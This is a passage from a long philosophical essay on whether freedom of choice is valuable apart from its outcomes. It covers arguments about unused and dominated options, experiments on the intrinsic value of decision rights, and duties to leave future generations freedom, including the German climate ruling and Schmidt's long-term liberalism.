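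Carter's arguments differ in how well they support the claim that freedom is valuable whatever the options. The argument from ignorance covers options that may turn out to be useful, but not those that people know will always be bad. Serena Olsaretti offered another instrumental reason in 2005. People are less likely to embrace a good way of living if they feel that someone has forced it on them, so they may get more out of belonging to a community or exercising if they are able not to. This reason applies even when people know what they will want in the future, but it depends on what they believe about their options, and it has exceptions. For example, most people would be just as glad to be alive if they had no means of killing themselves.

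Bad options are a harder test for the view that options are good as ends. Cote discusses an argument by Johan Gustafsson (2019) that starts with a person who has one orange. She then receives two identical oranges to choose from as well. Gustafsson says that she has gained nothing of intrinsic value, since no rational person could care which of the three she takes. Next, one of the new oranges rots and the other dries out. She has as many options as before, and some of them are worse, so the value of her freedom cannot have risen. She therefore gains nothing from having two bad oranges in addition to a good one. Gustafsson concludes that freedom is not valuable as an end, because if it were, every additional option would add some value.

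Cote rejects both steps. Even three identical oranges give the person a tiny amount of freedom, because her life will differ in some way depending on which she takes. After two of them spoil, her options differ more from one another, so she has more responsibility for what happens. She might even take some pride in choosing sensibly, since people often choose badly. Cote also questions whether any preferences are irrational.

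He has a formula for the intrinsic value of freedom that makes this precise:

intrinsic value = (D − 1) × Σv(x), over all x in the set

D measures how different the options are from one another, and equals 1 if there is only one option. The term v(x) measures the quality of an option, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how far it makes the person responsible for what she does. A cashier who hands over the till because she would otherwise be killed has an alternative, but it is so bad that we would hardly hold her responsible for handing over the money.

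The formula gives an odd result for the oranges. With three fresh oranges, D might be 1.01 and v might be 1 for each, so the intrinsic value is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. When two of them spoil, D might rise to 2 and their v might fall to 0.5, so the value becomes 1 × 2 = 2. The person's freedom is more valuable as an end because two of her oranges have gone bad. Gustafsson is wrong to assume that making options worse cannot increase the value of a choice, since it can also make them more varied. But it is hard to believe that the person has gained anything worth wanting. By the same reasoning, a ministry with four nearly identical nursing courses could make its students' freedom more valuable by making three of the courses worse in different ways.

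Cote can consistently reply that the gain is small and that her overall situation is worse. But this doesn't resolve the dispute, because he needs to persuade the people who see no gain at all. The example counts against the idea that dominated options, like those in the cleanest version of the nurse's case, are valuable as ends.

### A good to promote or something people owe one another

Carter and Cote both treat freedom as a good that it is better to have more of. The claim that freedom matters whatever the options can also rest on respect. On this view, people owe it to one another not to interfere with any of their options, because each person can set her own aims. In 2018, the philosopher Ralf Bader described this as the difference between promoting freedom and respecting it.

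Promoting freedom and respecting it can require different things. If a landslide blocks the only road to the engineering college, anyone who wants to promote freedom has a reason to clear it. Respect for the students' freedom gives no such reason, since nobody has interfered with them. Similarly, the ministry might increase total freedom by closing one course to one student in order to open two to another, but the student who loses a course could still complain that the ministry had taken it from her. Her complaint does not depend on her wanting the course, so, unlike the argument from ignorance, it would still hold if we knew everything she will want.

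Steiner went furthest in separating justice from what is good for people. As Carter explains, Steiner wants to hold that everyone has a right to equal freedom without claiming that freedom is good. But if equality were all that mattered, very little freedom for everyone would be as just as a great deal. Steiner avoids this conclusion by arguing that the total freedom of a group never changes, so one person's loss is always another's gain. Carter disagrees because he thinks the total can rise or fall with how a society arranges property, how scarce its resources are and how willing people are to cooperate.

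If Carter is right about that, we need some reason to prefer more freedom for everyone to less. He therefore combines the two ideas, holding that people have a right to equal freedom because they are owed respect as equals, and that they should also have a certain level of it, perhaps as much as equality allows. On this view, a government that withdrew the same three courses from every student would treat them equally but still leave them with less of something good.

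Respect also gives a different reason for leaving people free to choose badly. In *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), Kramer argued that stopping a competent adult from harming herself, for her own good, treats her as someone who cannot be trusted to judge. A person can accept this and still think that taking the harmful option would be a serious mistake. Like Gerald Dworkin's point about recognition, the argument applies only when distrust is the motive. If a ministry short of money also had some reason of respect to keep its courses open, that reason would need another ground, such as the chance to decline that each closure takes away. That ground relies on Hurka's argument about rejected options and faces the same difficulties.

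Options to harm other people are harder to defend as valuable. Bader objected that if the freedom to torture counts as a freedom, then freedom as such cannot always be a reason not to interfere. He preferred to count only permissible actions as freedoms, but Carter rejects moral definitions of this kind. The alternative is that there is always some reason not to interfere, but other reasons easily outweigh it in cases like torture. Evidence for such a weak reason is hard to find. We would object if the state locked up harmless people to make torture impossible, but the many innocent things they could no longer do would be enough to explain our objection.

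People's relations to one another can also affect the value of their freedom. Boccacci considers a slave whose benevolent master hardly ever interferes with her. Carter and Kramer reply that she is still less free than she would be without a master, because he may interfere later and because she may be unable to do some things without being punished. Boccacci accepts that this is true of most masters, but thinks we can imagine cases in which having a master does not reduce the amount of freedom a slave has. A slave with a rich and generous master might even have more options than she would if she were destitute and had no master.

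He argues that in such a case she loses part of the value of her freedom. She may be free to speak and to worship, but because she has these freedoms only by her master's permission, they no longer help to make her a free citizen, and so they lose a constitutive value they would otherwise have had. Uncertainty can also make her freedom less useful. In one of Boccacci's examples, lunch is worth 5 to her now or 10 later, and coffee is worth 7 now or 15 later. If she is sure of being free later, she should have lunch first, for a total of 20 instead of 17. But if she thinks there is less than a 40% chance that her master will leave her free later, she should have coffee first. If she can't estimate the chance, she may well choose the wrong order.

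Kramer imagines a giant who is strong enough to rule a whole village but dislikes interfering with people and goes to live in distant hills. He thinks her existence doesn't make the villagers less free, since there is practically no chance that she will use her power. Using Boccacci's distinction, we can agree about how much freedom the villagers have and still disagree about whether freedom is worth less to people who have it only because someone more powerful leaves them alone.

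## Experiments on whether people value choosing for its own sake, 2011 to 2026

Most of the arguments about unused options rest on readers' reactions to imagined cases, such as the nurse's. Psychologists and economists have also tested whether people will give up money to make a decision themselves.

In 2013 Ernst Fehr and colleagues reported that people in charge of a decision often kept it even when delegating would have brought them large expected gains. They may have enjoyed deciding, but they may also have distrusted the other person's judgement, overrated their own or disliked the risk. Refusing to delegate is therefore weak evidence by itself that people value choosing for its own sake. To test for that, an experimenter has to hold fixed what people can expect to get and see whether they still pay to decide.

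Economists call the authority to make a particular decision a decision right. They say it has intrinsic value if people will pay more for it than its expected results are worth to them. Philosophers use "intrinsic" more narrowly. Someone who pays to avoid the irritation of taking orders wants control as a means to peace of mind, but an economist would still say the decision right has intrinsic value to her.

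### Paying to keep a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a game between a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it, and she can delegate both decisions to the agent. More effort makes the project more likely to succeed. The principal states the lowest effort she would accept from the agent in order to delegate. At that level, she should be indifferent between delegating and keeping control.

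Suppose a participant has a 50% chance of winning 100 points if she keeps control, and will delegate only if the agent's effort gives her at least a 60% chance of the same prize. She seems to want compensation for giving up the decision. To check this, the experimenters present the same two chances as lotteries that involve no decision, and ask what guaranteed payment she would consider as good as each. If she says 48 points for the 50% lottery and 57 for the 60% lottery, control was worth 9 points to her. The experimenters compare her own valuations because a cautious person might value both lotteries at less than their average payout.

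Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2017) report in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* that the Swiss participants attached an economically meaningful value to deciding for themselves. This value was higher when more money was at stake and when the interests of principal and agent were more closely aligned. If participants valued deciding only as protection against an agent's selfish choices, we would expect the value to shrink as interests converged, because a principal has less to fear from an agent who wants the same result.

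Bartling and colleagues also argued that neither attitudes to risk nor an illusion of control explained the premium. They acknowledged they could not tell whether principals wanted to affect the agent's earnings or disliked having the agent affect theirs.

Researchers can also hold expected results fixed by asking people what they expect. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one. Participants separately estimated the chance of each. Based on those estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about expected money. They bet on themselves in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to do so. If a partner had a 50% chance of being right, someone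 with this preference would still bet on herself when she thought her own chance was only about 43% to 46%.

These estimates largely control for overconfidence, since a participant who overrates her knowledge should overrate it in her estimate too. But the bet differs from the choices philosophers usually discuss. The participant chooses where to place her money either way, and her bet changes only whose knowledge determines the result. She could be paying to rely on her own abilities without wanting more options.

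Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found a similar reluctance to delegate in a simple choice task where people could gain or lose money. Participants paid to control their own payoffs more often than they would have if they had been maximizing their earnings. The experimenters measured how well participants thought they did at the task, and concluded that neither overconfidence nor a lack of information explained the result.

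The participants tended to keep decisions that could bring losses as well as those that could bring gains. The premium for control over losses is evidence against some explanations of their choices. For example, people who wanted credit for good results and no blame for bad ones would have delegated only the decisions that could bring losses.

### Choice, power and interference

When a person decides for herself, she usually gets to choose, may affect other people, and avoids having someone else decide for her. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) designed an experiment to separate these three things. They say a person has freedom when her own preferences determine what happens to her, and power when her preferences determine what happens to someone else. She experiences interference when someone else's preferences determine what happens to her.

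The participants, 244 students in Cologne, played a card game in pairs. One player, the bidder, could buy the right to pick one of two cards. Each card was green or red on her side, and green paid more. If she failed to buy the right, her partner picked a card from another box according to the colours on the partner's side. The bidder could not see those colours and did not know which card her partner would prefer.

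The bidder offered between 0 and 100 points, and the computer then drew a price at random. If her bid was at least as high as the price, she got the right and paid the price rather than her bid. It was best for her to bid exactly what the right was worth to her, since a higher bid could only make her buy it for more than that.

In one round, green paid 75 points and red paid 25. The bidder could be sure of 75 if she made the decision, but had an even chance of 75 or 25, or 50 on average, if her partner did. Someone indifferent to risk should therefore have bid 25. A cautious person should have bid more, so participants later chose between certain payments and similar gambles. For example, a bidder who valued the gamble at a certain 45 points should have bid 30. If she bid 41, caution would not explain the extra 11 points.

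Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated that this unexplained premium averaged about 20% of the difference between the high and low payoffs. In the round just described, that was 10 or 11 points, or a little under a euro. The premium varied widely, and in at least a quarter of cases people bid no more than expected from their caution.

The calculations already include the benefit of deciding after the colours are known, so neither option value nor the uncertainty about future tastes in Kreps's theorem can explain the premium.

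To find out what people were paying for, the experimenters varied what the bidder got if she won:

| What the bidder gets if she wins | Does she choose? | Does she affect her partner's payoff? | Does she avoid her partner's interference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards, with different payoffs for her partner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two cards, with the same payoff for her partner | Yes | No | Yes |
| One card, which is always green on her side | No | No | Yes |

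If people liked power, they should have bid more when their choice affected the partner, but bids did not differ significantly among bidders facing the same payoffs for themselves. If they liked choosing, they should have paid a larger premium for two cards than for one, but the premiums did not differ significantly once the analysis allowed for attitudes to risk. Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded that most participants valued the decision right because they disliked letting someone else interfere with their outcomes.

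The one-card condition closely resembles the nurse's case. A bidder with two cards picks the green one and leaves the red one, which is a dominated option once she has seen the colours. Players with the decision right took the card that paid them more over 98% of the time. A bidder with one card gets green without having a red card to reject. On the intrinsic view, the red card should have been worth something even though she would never take it, but the experiment found no sign that people would pay for it.

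This is evidence against a large premium for choosing, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. In the 75-and-25 round, the premium averaged about 19 points in both conditions among the 64 bidders whose behaviour was best explained by dislike of interference. The difference between conditions had a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so nearly half of their premium for two cards could have come from the choice itself. A red card is also a trivial alternative. Someone might pay nothing to be able to reject it, yet care a good deal about being able to reject a career in engineering.

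The evidence that people dislike interference rests entirely on comparing the auction with the later lottery questions, because winning let bidders avoid interference in every version of the game. If people tend to bid too much in auctions, for example, this would look like dislike of interference. Neri and Rommeswinkel thought this kind of explanation unlikely, because people had also valued decision rights in games without an auction. But those games also involved another person, and did not separate interference from the other motives.

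Their classification of individual participants gives only limited evidence of whether people disliked interference or liked freedom. The interference model fitted best for 56% of participants in the two-card conditions, but liking for freedom predicted the same bids there. The two explanations predicted different bids in the one-card condition, where dislike of interference fitted 77% of participants, though there were only 22 of them.

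### A conflicting result from France and Japan

Ferreira and colleagues published a refined version of the Swiss experiment in 2020, with participants in France and Japan. They distinguished between desires for power, for independence from others, and for self-reliance. Participants in both countries paid to keep control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country, which surprised the experimenters.

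Both experiments found little evidence of a desire for power, but their other findings conflict. If the Cologne participants mainly wanted to keep other people from deciding for them, it is surprising that independence from others did not matter in France and Japan. If people pay to rely on themselves, the Cologne bidders should have paid less for a single green card, since their own decision no longer produced the result.

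The difference between the tasks may explain this. Picking green over red requires no judgement, so a bidder with two cards hardly relies on herself more than a bidder with one. A principal who sets her own effort has more to do. Both motives may therefore be real, and self-reliance may become important when a decision requires some skill or thought.

The quiz experiment fits this suggestion. Partners did not know when someone else's earnings depended on their answers, so they were not imposing their wishes on anyone. Participants still paid to have their earnings depend on their own answers instead. We can call this a dislike of interference only if we broaden "interference" to include the effects of what other people happen to do.

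Other research supports the idea that people mind being subject to another person's will. In an experiment by Butler and Miller that Neri and Rommeswinkel discuss, participants demanded more compensation for depending on someone who could foresee and intend the consequences than for depending on a random device. When the other person had to act without foreseeing the consequences or knowing his own preferences, participants demanded no more than for the device. They apparently minded the other person's intentions rather than the mere involvement of a human being.

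People differ in how much they mind interference. *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2019) tested whether people reject interference only to change the outcome. The study focused on a preference for authorship, a wish to have brought about the result oneself, which is closer to self-reliance than to a general dislike of other people's involvement.

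Which motive people have matters to the philosophical dispute. A desire for self-reliance fits Sen's idea that choosing is itself a valuable activity, and Hurka's view that it is good to affect the world through one's intentions. A dislike of interference fits better with the view that choice matters because letting people choose respects them. That dislike gives people a reason to object when a ministry makes a decision for them, but no reason to want a choice of forty courses rather than four.

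### Brain responses to the prospect of choosing

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, also found evidence that people value choice, without asking them to pay for it. Participants saw cues that signaled whether they would get to choose in the upcoming trial. They said they liked the choice cues more, even though trials with and without a choice offered the same money. Brain scans showed that anticipating a choice increased activity in regions linking the cortex with the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that also responds to money and other rewards.

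A 2019 study, *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, repeated the comparison between the two kinds of cue. Cues for choice produced more activity in the putamen (part of the striatum) on both sides of the brain, and in the insula and cingulate cortex. The putamen result, which came from a search limited to regions the researchers had selected in advance, broadly supports the earlier finding.

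We cannot tell from these responses whether people value choice as an end. The striatum also responds to money, because people have learned what money can do for them. People who have usually done better when they chose for themselves could come to enjoy the prospect of choosing in the same way, and they would still enjoy it in an experiment where choosing brought no extra money.

### A decision right is not a larger option set

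Even a large premium for deciding would not show that people want more options. If the ministry kept all four courses open but had a clerk assign each applicant to one, the number of courses would stay the same, but the woman would lose the right to decide between them. If the ministry instead cut the courses to two and let her pick, she would have fewer options but keep the decision. Someone could strongly resent the first change and not mind the second.

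Most of these experiments measured what people would pay to decide for themselves or to rely on their own abilities, rather than whether they valued options they would not use. Among the experiments on decision rights, the comparison between one card and two in Cologne comes nearest to testing the value of an unused option, and it found no significant effect. A fuller test would first establish what a person wants and make sure she can have it, then see whether she would pay to add alternatives she was certain to reject. It would also need to vary the number of alternatives and how much they differed, since we can learn little about a choice of careers from an experiment with one red card.

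*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries and asked them directly to compare sets of options available to other people. The overwhelming majority gave answers that the researchers interpreted as attaching intrinsic value to freedom. When ranking sets by how much freedom they gave, a large majority used rules based on the size of the set. Respondents used a much wider mix of rules when ranking the same sets by welfare. The results were similar across countries.

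Many people therefore seem to share the intuition behind Pattanaik and Xu's theorem that a larger set of options gives more freedom, though most theorists think counting options is too crude. People's different rankings for welfare suggest that they also distinguish between how free someone is and how well off she is, as Sen did.

The survey gives better evidence about option sets than the experiments on decision rights do, but spectators give up nothing when they make their judgements. Someone who says that a stranger should have ten options instead of two might not pay a euro to have the other eight herself. A spectator may also favour the larger set because she is unsure what the stranger will want. Her preference is evidence of intrinsic value only if that uncertainty plays no part in it. Kreps's theorem creates this difficulty for any ranking of sets.

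### From what people value to what is valuable

People's willingness to pay for control is evidence that they value it, but they could be wrong to, as they could be when they pay for lucky charms. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured their participants' choices against the aim of making the most money, and so described the participants as tending to "under-delegate". If control is worth having, the same payments look sensible, but we can't tell from the payments whether it is.

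Someone who thinks that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants can more easily infer that choosing is valuable from the fact that people value it. On this theory, a well-informed participant who still wants to make her own decision is better off making it. But control would then be good for her because she wants it, and would do nothing for someone who was happy to delegate. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that freedom is valuable for everyone, whatever they want.

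Many of the thousands of people surveyed share the intuition that freedom matters, and philosophers who appeal to intuitions about imagined cases cannot simply ignore this. The agreement is useful evidence that the intuition is not confined to a few philosophers with unusual tastes. It is weaker evidence that the intuition is correct, since everyone has grown up in a world where people with few options tend to fare badly. Dasgupta's warning that values that seem intrinsic may have instrumental roots applies to survey respondents as much as to philosophers.

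Someone who cares only about outcomes can also accept that paying a premium for control is rational, since avoiding resentment at taking orders or gaining satisfaction from deciding may be worth the money.

The nurse has no such feelings about the withdrawn courses, because she never learns that they are gone. The participants in the games always knew whether the decision was theirs, so their willingness to pay may depend on that knowledge. A study closer to the nurse's case could let participants believe they had rejected several real options when only one had been available, then ask fully informed spectators whether the participants had lost anything. If most spectators said yes, we would know that the intuition does not depend on the loser's feelings, though a defender of the outcome-only view could still say the spectators were mistaken.

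## The argument extended to future generations, 1982 to 2023

Nobody can ask people who have not been born what a decision is worth to them, as experimenters could ask a student in Cologne. We have more reason to leave future people a choice because we know so little about what they will want. But it is less clear who could complain if we left them fewer options.

### Leaving opportunities instead of welfare

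Natural resource economists usually asked whether later generations would be at least as well off as earlier ones. In 1982 Talbot Page objected that we can control much of what we pass on to our successors but cannot ensure that they will be happy or hardworking. He concluded that justice between generations should concern opportunities. Someone who cares only about outcomes can agree, since opportunities may lead to good outcomes that we cannot ensure directly. A parent who cannot make a child happy may pay for her schooling for the same reason.

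In *Sustainable Freedom of Choice*, Weikard (1996) applied the work of Sen and of Pattanaik and Xu to future generations, and argued that we owe them at least as much freedom of choice as we have. On his view, a society may use up a resource as long as its successors keep their essential choices. He rejected maximising total freedom over time because it would let one generation take options from another whenever doing so raised the total.

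Weikard accepts that if we knew everything, locking in the best course of action would not reduce welfare, but he thinks something would still be missing. His example is a student who chooses philosophy or mathematics over law because law would settle her occupation. She finds a lawyer's job interesting but does not want all her important decisions to be behind her. Weikard concludes that choice has intrinsic value and that we should respect later generations' autonomy by leaving decisions to them. But the student's wish concerns her own life. A person born under a settled form of government still has her career, marriage and religion to decide, so we cannot infer from the example whether she loses anything when her generation cannot choose its government.

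In 1998 the economist Alessandro Vercelli argued that sustainable development should preserve a diverse set of options for future people. Schmidt calls this the first academic work he could find that appeals to future people's options, though Weikard's paper is two years older. Preserving diversity is again a form of insurance, and a better aim than preserving a large number of options, since ten similar energy sources may all be useless to people whose needs have changed.

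Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, estimated how much extinction risk is acceptable, based on three obligations: maintaining options, fairness, and humanity's unfinished business. All his estimates were at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century, which includes disasters short of extinction, at about one in six.

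Tonn calls extinction the worst case for maintaining options because it leaves future generations none. But extinction also removes everyone who could have had those options. When the ministry withdraws three courses, the nurse has fewer to choose from. If she had never been born, she would have had no courses, but nobody would have been deprived of them. Schmidt asks whether we should only "make people free" or should also "make free people", that is, bring people into existence who will be free. The loss of options counts against extinction only if we should also make free people. Someone who cares only about outcomes can oppose extinction more directly, because it prevents so many good lives.

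### A court's ruling on freedom over time

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) concerned a climate act that parliament passed in December 2019. The act required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, but contained too little detail about later years. The complainants included German minors, people living near the German coast, and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal.

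The legal scholar Mathias Hong sets out the court's reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023). The court held that the state's constitutional duty to protect the climate includes reaching climate neutrality. To meet the temperature goal, Germany can emit only a limited amount more, and the act allowed it to emit nearly all of that by 2030. The state would then have a constitutional duty to restrict almost every activity that causes emissions. So by permitting high emissions now, parliament was already limiting what people could do later. The complainants compared this to driving towards a cliff, where braking later means braking harder.

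The court held that fundamental rights are "intertemporal guarantees of freedom" and that the state must spread opportunities for freedom proportionately across generations. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to make better provision for the years after 2030, and rejected the rest of the complaints. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65%, set a target of 88% for 2040, and made neutrality by 2045 binding.

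The court was concerned that one generation should not emit so much that the next would have to abstain almost entirely. It did not require the state to preserve every option, since it confirmed that Germany must stop adding to global warming. The ruling also does not show that an unused option has value, because people expected to use the freedoms at stake.

The right the court enforced also belongs only to people already alive. The court recognised a duty to protect the life and health of future generations, but held that the unborn "do not yet carry any fundamental rights". A fifteen-year-old could therefore object to the restrictions she would face in 2040, but nobody could bring the same complaint on behalf of someone not yet born.

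### Why reasons for present freedom carry over

Several philosophers had concluded that liberals cannot do justice to future people, because protecting them means restricting what people do now, such as driving cars that burn a lot of fuel. Schmidt replies that they overlook the freedom of future people. He defends what he calls long-term liberalism, the view that freedom should be a central goal of institutions, policies and social norms, and that we should often care particularly about how much freedom people will have in the long run.

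Schmidt first argues that the reasons for valuing freedom now will still apply later. Some of these reasons concern individuals. People's tastes change unpredictably, and Schmidt adds that it makes sense to explore before committing to a career or a partner. Psychologists have argued that people without choices come to feel helpless, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that people need some choice to express who they are. Unless future people are very different from us in these respects, they will need freedom for the same purposes.

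Other reasons concern whole societies. People want different things, and in a free society they can learn from one another's attempts to live differently. Schmidt argues that these benefits grow over longer periods, because a discovery can help every later generation and an experiment with serious drawbacks has more time to produce benefits that outweigh them. He compares this to basic research, which may be a poor investment for people who need results within a decade but a good one for people who can use them for centuries.

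This is a good argument for letting people experiment, but a weaker one for preserving any particular option, because the more our successors differ from us, the less we can tell which options they will use. Schmidt recommends investing in knowledge, wealth and effective public institutions, which are useful to successors whatever their aims and let them create many options that we have never thought of. They may be unable to recreate other options, such as those that depend on an extinct species, so the case for preserving these is stronger.

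### How many people, and how free?

Schmidt's argument from scale begins with the number of people who may live in the future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate an expected 10¹⁴ future people if humanity stays on Earth, or about 10,000 for every person alive today (reported in Schmidt and Barrett 2023, *Longtermist Political Philosophy*). Suppose a regime would leave all of them with very little freedom. An action that lowers the chance of that regime by one in ten thousand protects 10 billion people in expectation, more than are alive now.

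The calculation assumes that the effects last. If there were a 1% chance each year that later people would undo the change, it would last about a hundred years on average, however long humanity survived. The argument therefore applies mainly to changes that are very hard to reverse. Schmidt's examples include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and totalitarian rule entrenched perhaps with AI. He also allows for a shorter horizon of several hundred to several thousand years, which would still include far more people than are alive today.

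By the same reasoning, anyone who could make a free society permanent would have a strong reason to do it.

The argument from level is that future people might be much freer than we are. People's capabilities have grown greatly since industrialisation. Automation could free them from work they would rather not do, and better medicine could give them longer, healthier lives. Many societies have only recently relaxed their restrictions on women and their norms about sex and family life. If much larger gains are possible, more is lost if humanity settles into a condition that rules them out.

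But Schmidt also thinks that a gain in freedom matters more when it goes to someone who has little. If, for example, the value of a person's freedom were the square root of its amount, raising someone from 1 unit to 4 would add as much value as raising someone else from 100 to 121, since each would add 1. Schmidt therefore accepts that increasing the freedom of today's poorest people could sometimes take priority over giving more freedom to later generations who are already free.

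### Uncertainty and reversibility

Longtermists regard improving the very long-term future as a key moral priority. Schmidt argues that they should care about freedom even if they start from some other value. They can't be sure how their plans will turn out or whether their values are right, so it is better for them to support things that are good on many different assumptions. For example, there may be a tiny chance that a fundamentalist theocracy is the best form of government, but on most credible moral views it is far worse than liberal democracy.

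Schmidt also appeals to option value. Later generations will know more about their own circumstances and may have better evidence and moral arguments, so we should avoid decisions they could not reverse. Arrow, Fisher and Henry made a similar argument about irreversible investments, but in Schmidt's version people may learn what is right as well as what they want.

But option value shrinks as people become more certain of the answer, so someone certain of her values will see no reason to wait. Schmidt can reply that people are often more certain than they should be, and that those most eager to make their values permanent may be the most overconfident.

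On other questions, we have little reason to keep an option open. Few people would want to make it easy for a later generation to bring back slavery in case that generation finds new arguments for it. Schmidt's objection to locking in contested values seems right. But values become less contested when people suppress dissent, as well as when they find good arguments. So agreement is a reason to stop keeping an alternative open only if people were free to disagree.

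### Would future freedom swamp present freedom?

If there will be so many future people, protecting their freedom might seem to justify almost any restriction on people alive now. Schmidt calls this the Swamping Objection. He accepts some restrictions, such as those in climate policy, but argues that present and future freedom usually go together. Institutions tend to persist, so free institutions today make free institutions in a century more likely. Unfree institutions can also reinforce themselves, as when an economic elite uses its wealth to control politics and then grows richer. Schmidt adds that promises of a short dictatorship followed by lasting freedom have not turned out well.

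Schmidt makes a similar point about catastrophes. A nuclear war or severe pandemic could happen soon and would take away the freedom of people alive today, so they have their own reasons to prevent it. Risk can also reduce freedom before anything goes wrong. Schmidt imagines a man whose partner resolves to play Russian roulette with him in his sleep sometime that year. The man is already less free, because he is less likely to be able to use his future options. Schmidt also draws on Samuel Scheffler's idea that writing novels or building institutions would lose much of its point if humanity were about to end. If Scheffler is right, reducing the risk of extinction makes people's present options more valuable.

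Schmidt's replies suggest that conflicts are rare, but not that present freedom should win when one occurs. Suppose that a generation of intensive surveillance would halve the freedom of everyone now alive but lower the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand. On the estimate above, that reduction in risk would add an expected 10 billion future people. If they would all be free and creating free people counts as a gain, the expected gain in freedom would exceed the loss. Schmidt notes that longtermists can accept limits on what people may do to one another for the sake of the future. Respect for the people under surveillance would justify such a limit better than the usefulness of freedom would, because the calculation already includes that usefulness.

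### What Schmidt leaves open

All these arguments treat freedom as a means. Schmidt considers only its instrumental value. He says that liberals can believe freedom also has intrinsic value but do not have to, and he suspects that most of its value is instrumental.

Someone who holds the outcome-only view can therefore accept nearly everything Schmidt says. In the example that opened the dispute, where contented citizens live under a permanent world government, he can object that whoever set up the government probably knew less about its merits than they thought, and that later people will learn less because they cannot try anything else. But these instrumental arguments no longer apply if we stipulate that the government is the best possible and that there is nothing left to learn. This would not trouble Schmidt, who thinks political philosophers should ask what freedom does for actual societies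 instead of setting the facts aside. His advice is sensible for policymakers, but it doesn't answer whether freedom of choice matters apart from its outcomes.

### Respect for people not yet born

Some philosophers base duties to future people on respect. Schmidt briefly describes their proposals and thinks his own view captures part of the motivation for them.

Maria Paola Ferretti argued in 2023 that respect for persons requires us to guarantee everyone, including future people, "a certain measure of freedom". Schmidt interprets this as a minimum level. Present people can meet a minimum, whereas a duty to leave as much freedom as possible might never end. But a minimum gives no reason to object when people who have plenty of freedom lose an option, and the citizens of the permanent world government might be well above any reasonable minimum. Schmidt therefore adds that respect forbids severe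 and unjustified reductions above that level.

Andreas Bengtson argued in 2019 that we have a duty, which other reasons can outweigh, not to treat future generations paternalistically. Whether an act is paternalistic depends on its motive. People who burn fossil fuels because it is cheap may leave their successors with less freedom, but they are not acting for their successors' good. Founders who make an excellent government permanent because later people might foolishly replace it are acting paternalistically. Bengtson's duty thus applies to benign lock-in, which a minimum level would permit. It may not apply if the founders want to protect minorities from later majorities, because then they would be restraining some people for the good of others.

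Axel Gosseries and Jonathan Hoffmann hold that we should respect the "sovereignty" of future generations, meaning that each generation, like an independent country, is entitled to govern itself. This would explain why even a well-meaning and successful lock-in might wrong later people. But generations overlap, and the voters in a single election may include people born more than seventy years apart, so it is hard to say where one sovereign ends and the next begins.

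### Who is wronged if different people are born?

A change in policy can change who is born. A major decision about energy or government affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and a couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if the decision had gone the other way. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

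Suppose a society makes its form of government permanent, and two hundred years later a woman called Ana has fewer options than people would have had otherwise. If the society had kept its choices open, Ana would never have been born. So unlike the nurse, who would have had four courses if the ministry had acted differently, Ana would not have had more options. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say how the decision was worse for her.

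This is a serious problem for Sen's claim that losing unused options can make a person worse off, because the original decision took no options from anyone alive in Ana's time. Someone who thinks freedom has intrinsic value can still say that a world with more of it is better, even if it is better for nobody in particular. In his main argument, Schmidt likewise compares how much freedom people have in each possible future, so it does not matter whether the same people exist in each. He then has to decide whether adding more free people is itself an improvement, but he leaves that question open.

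Respect-based arguments seem more vulnerable because they usually concern what one person owes another. Schmidt suggests that we might have duties to types of future people, such as whoever is alive in 2200, without knowing who they will be. Similarly, a city can owe clean water to whoever moves into a new district. But Ana might still ask what complaint she has if she has benefited from the policy that supposedly wronged her type.

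If Ana falls below Ferretti's minimum, she has a better answer. She can complain that she has less freedom than every person is owed, without comparing her life with one in which she had more. A child born into slavery can make this complaint even if her parents met only because someone had enslaved them. A person above the minimum cannot give this answer.

Bengtson's objection to paternalism is strongest when someone has to keep enforcing the decision. If Ana campaigns for a different constitution and a court stops her under a 200-year-old rule, the rule interferes with her now. She would be the same person if the court let her continue, so we can compare what she can do with what she could have done. We cannot make that comparison if an earlier generation destroyed a forest long before she was born. The non-identity problem is therefore less of an obstacle to complaints about entrenched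 laws than to complaints about lost resources. One can defend sovereignty in a similar way, since a people may remain the same people while its members change.

The German court avoided the problem by enforcing only the rights of people who already existed. Palombella (2023), in *Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights*, asks whether future people can have a right to the conditions of their survival, although they do not yet exist and it is not settled who they will be. Even if they can, that right does not include a right to choose between several good forms of government.

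### A free constitution that nobody can change

Imagine a country adopts an excellent liberal constitution and makes it impossible to amend. For the next thousand years, everyone can speak, worship, travel, marry and work as they like, but the people as a whole cannot choose a different constitution.

Partial examples of this already exist. Some constitutions, including Germany's, have "eternity clauses" that put certain principles beyond amendment. According to its preamble, the US Constitution was established partly to secure "the Blessings of Liberty to ourselves and our Posterity", and Schmidt and Barrett observe that it still greatly constrains what Americans can decide.

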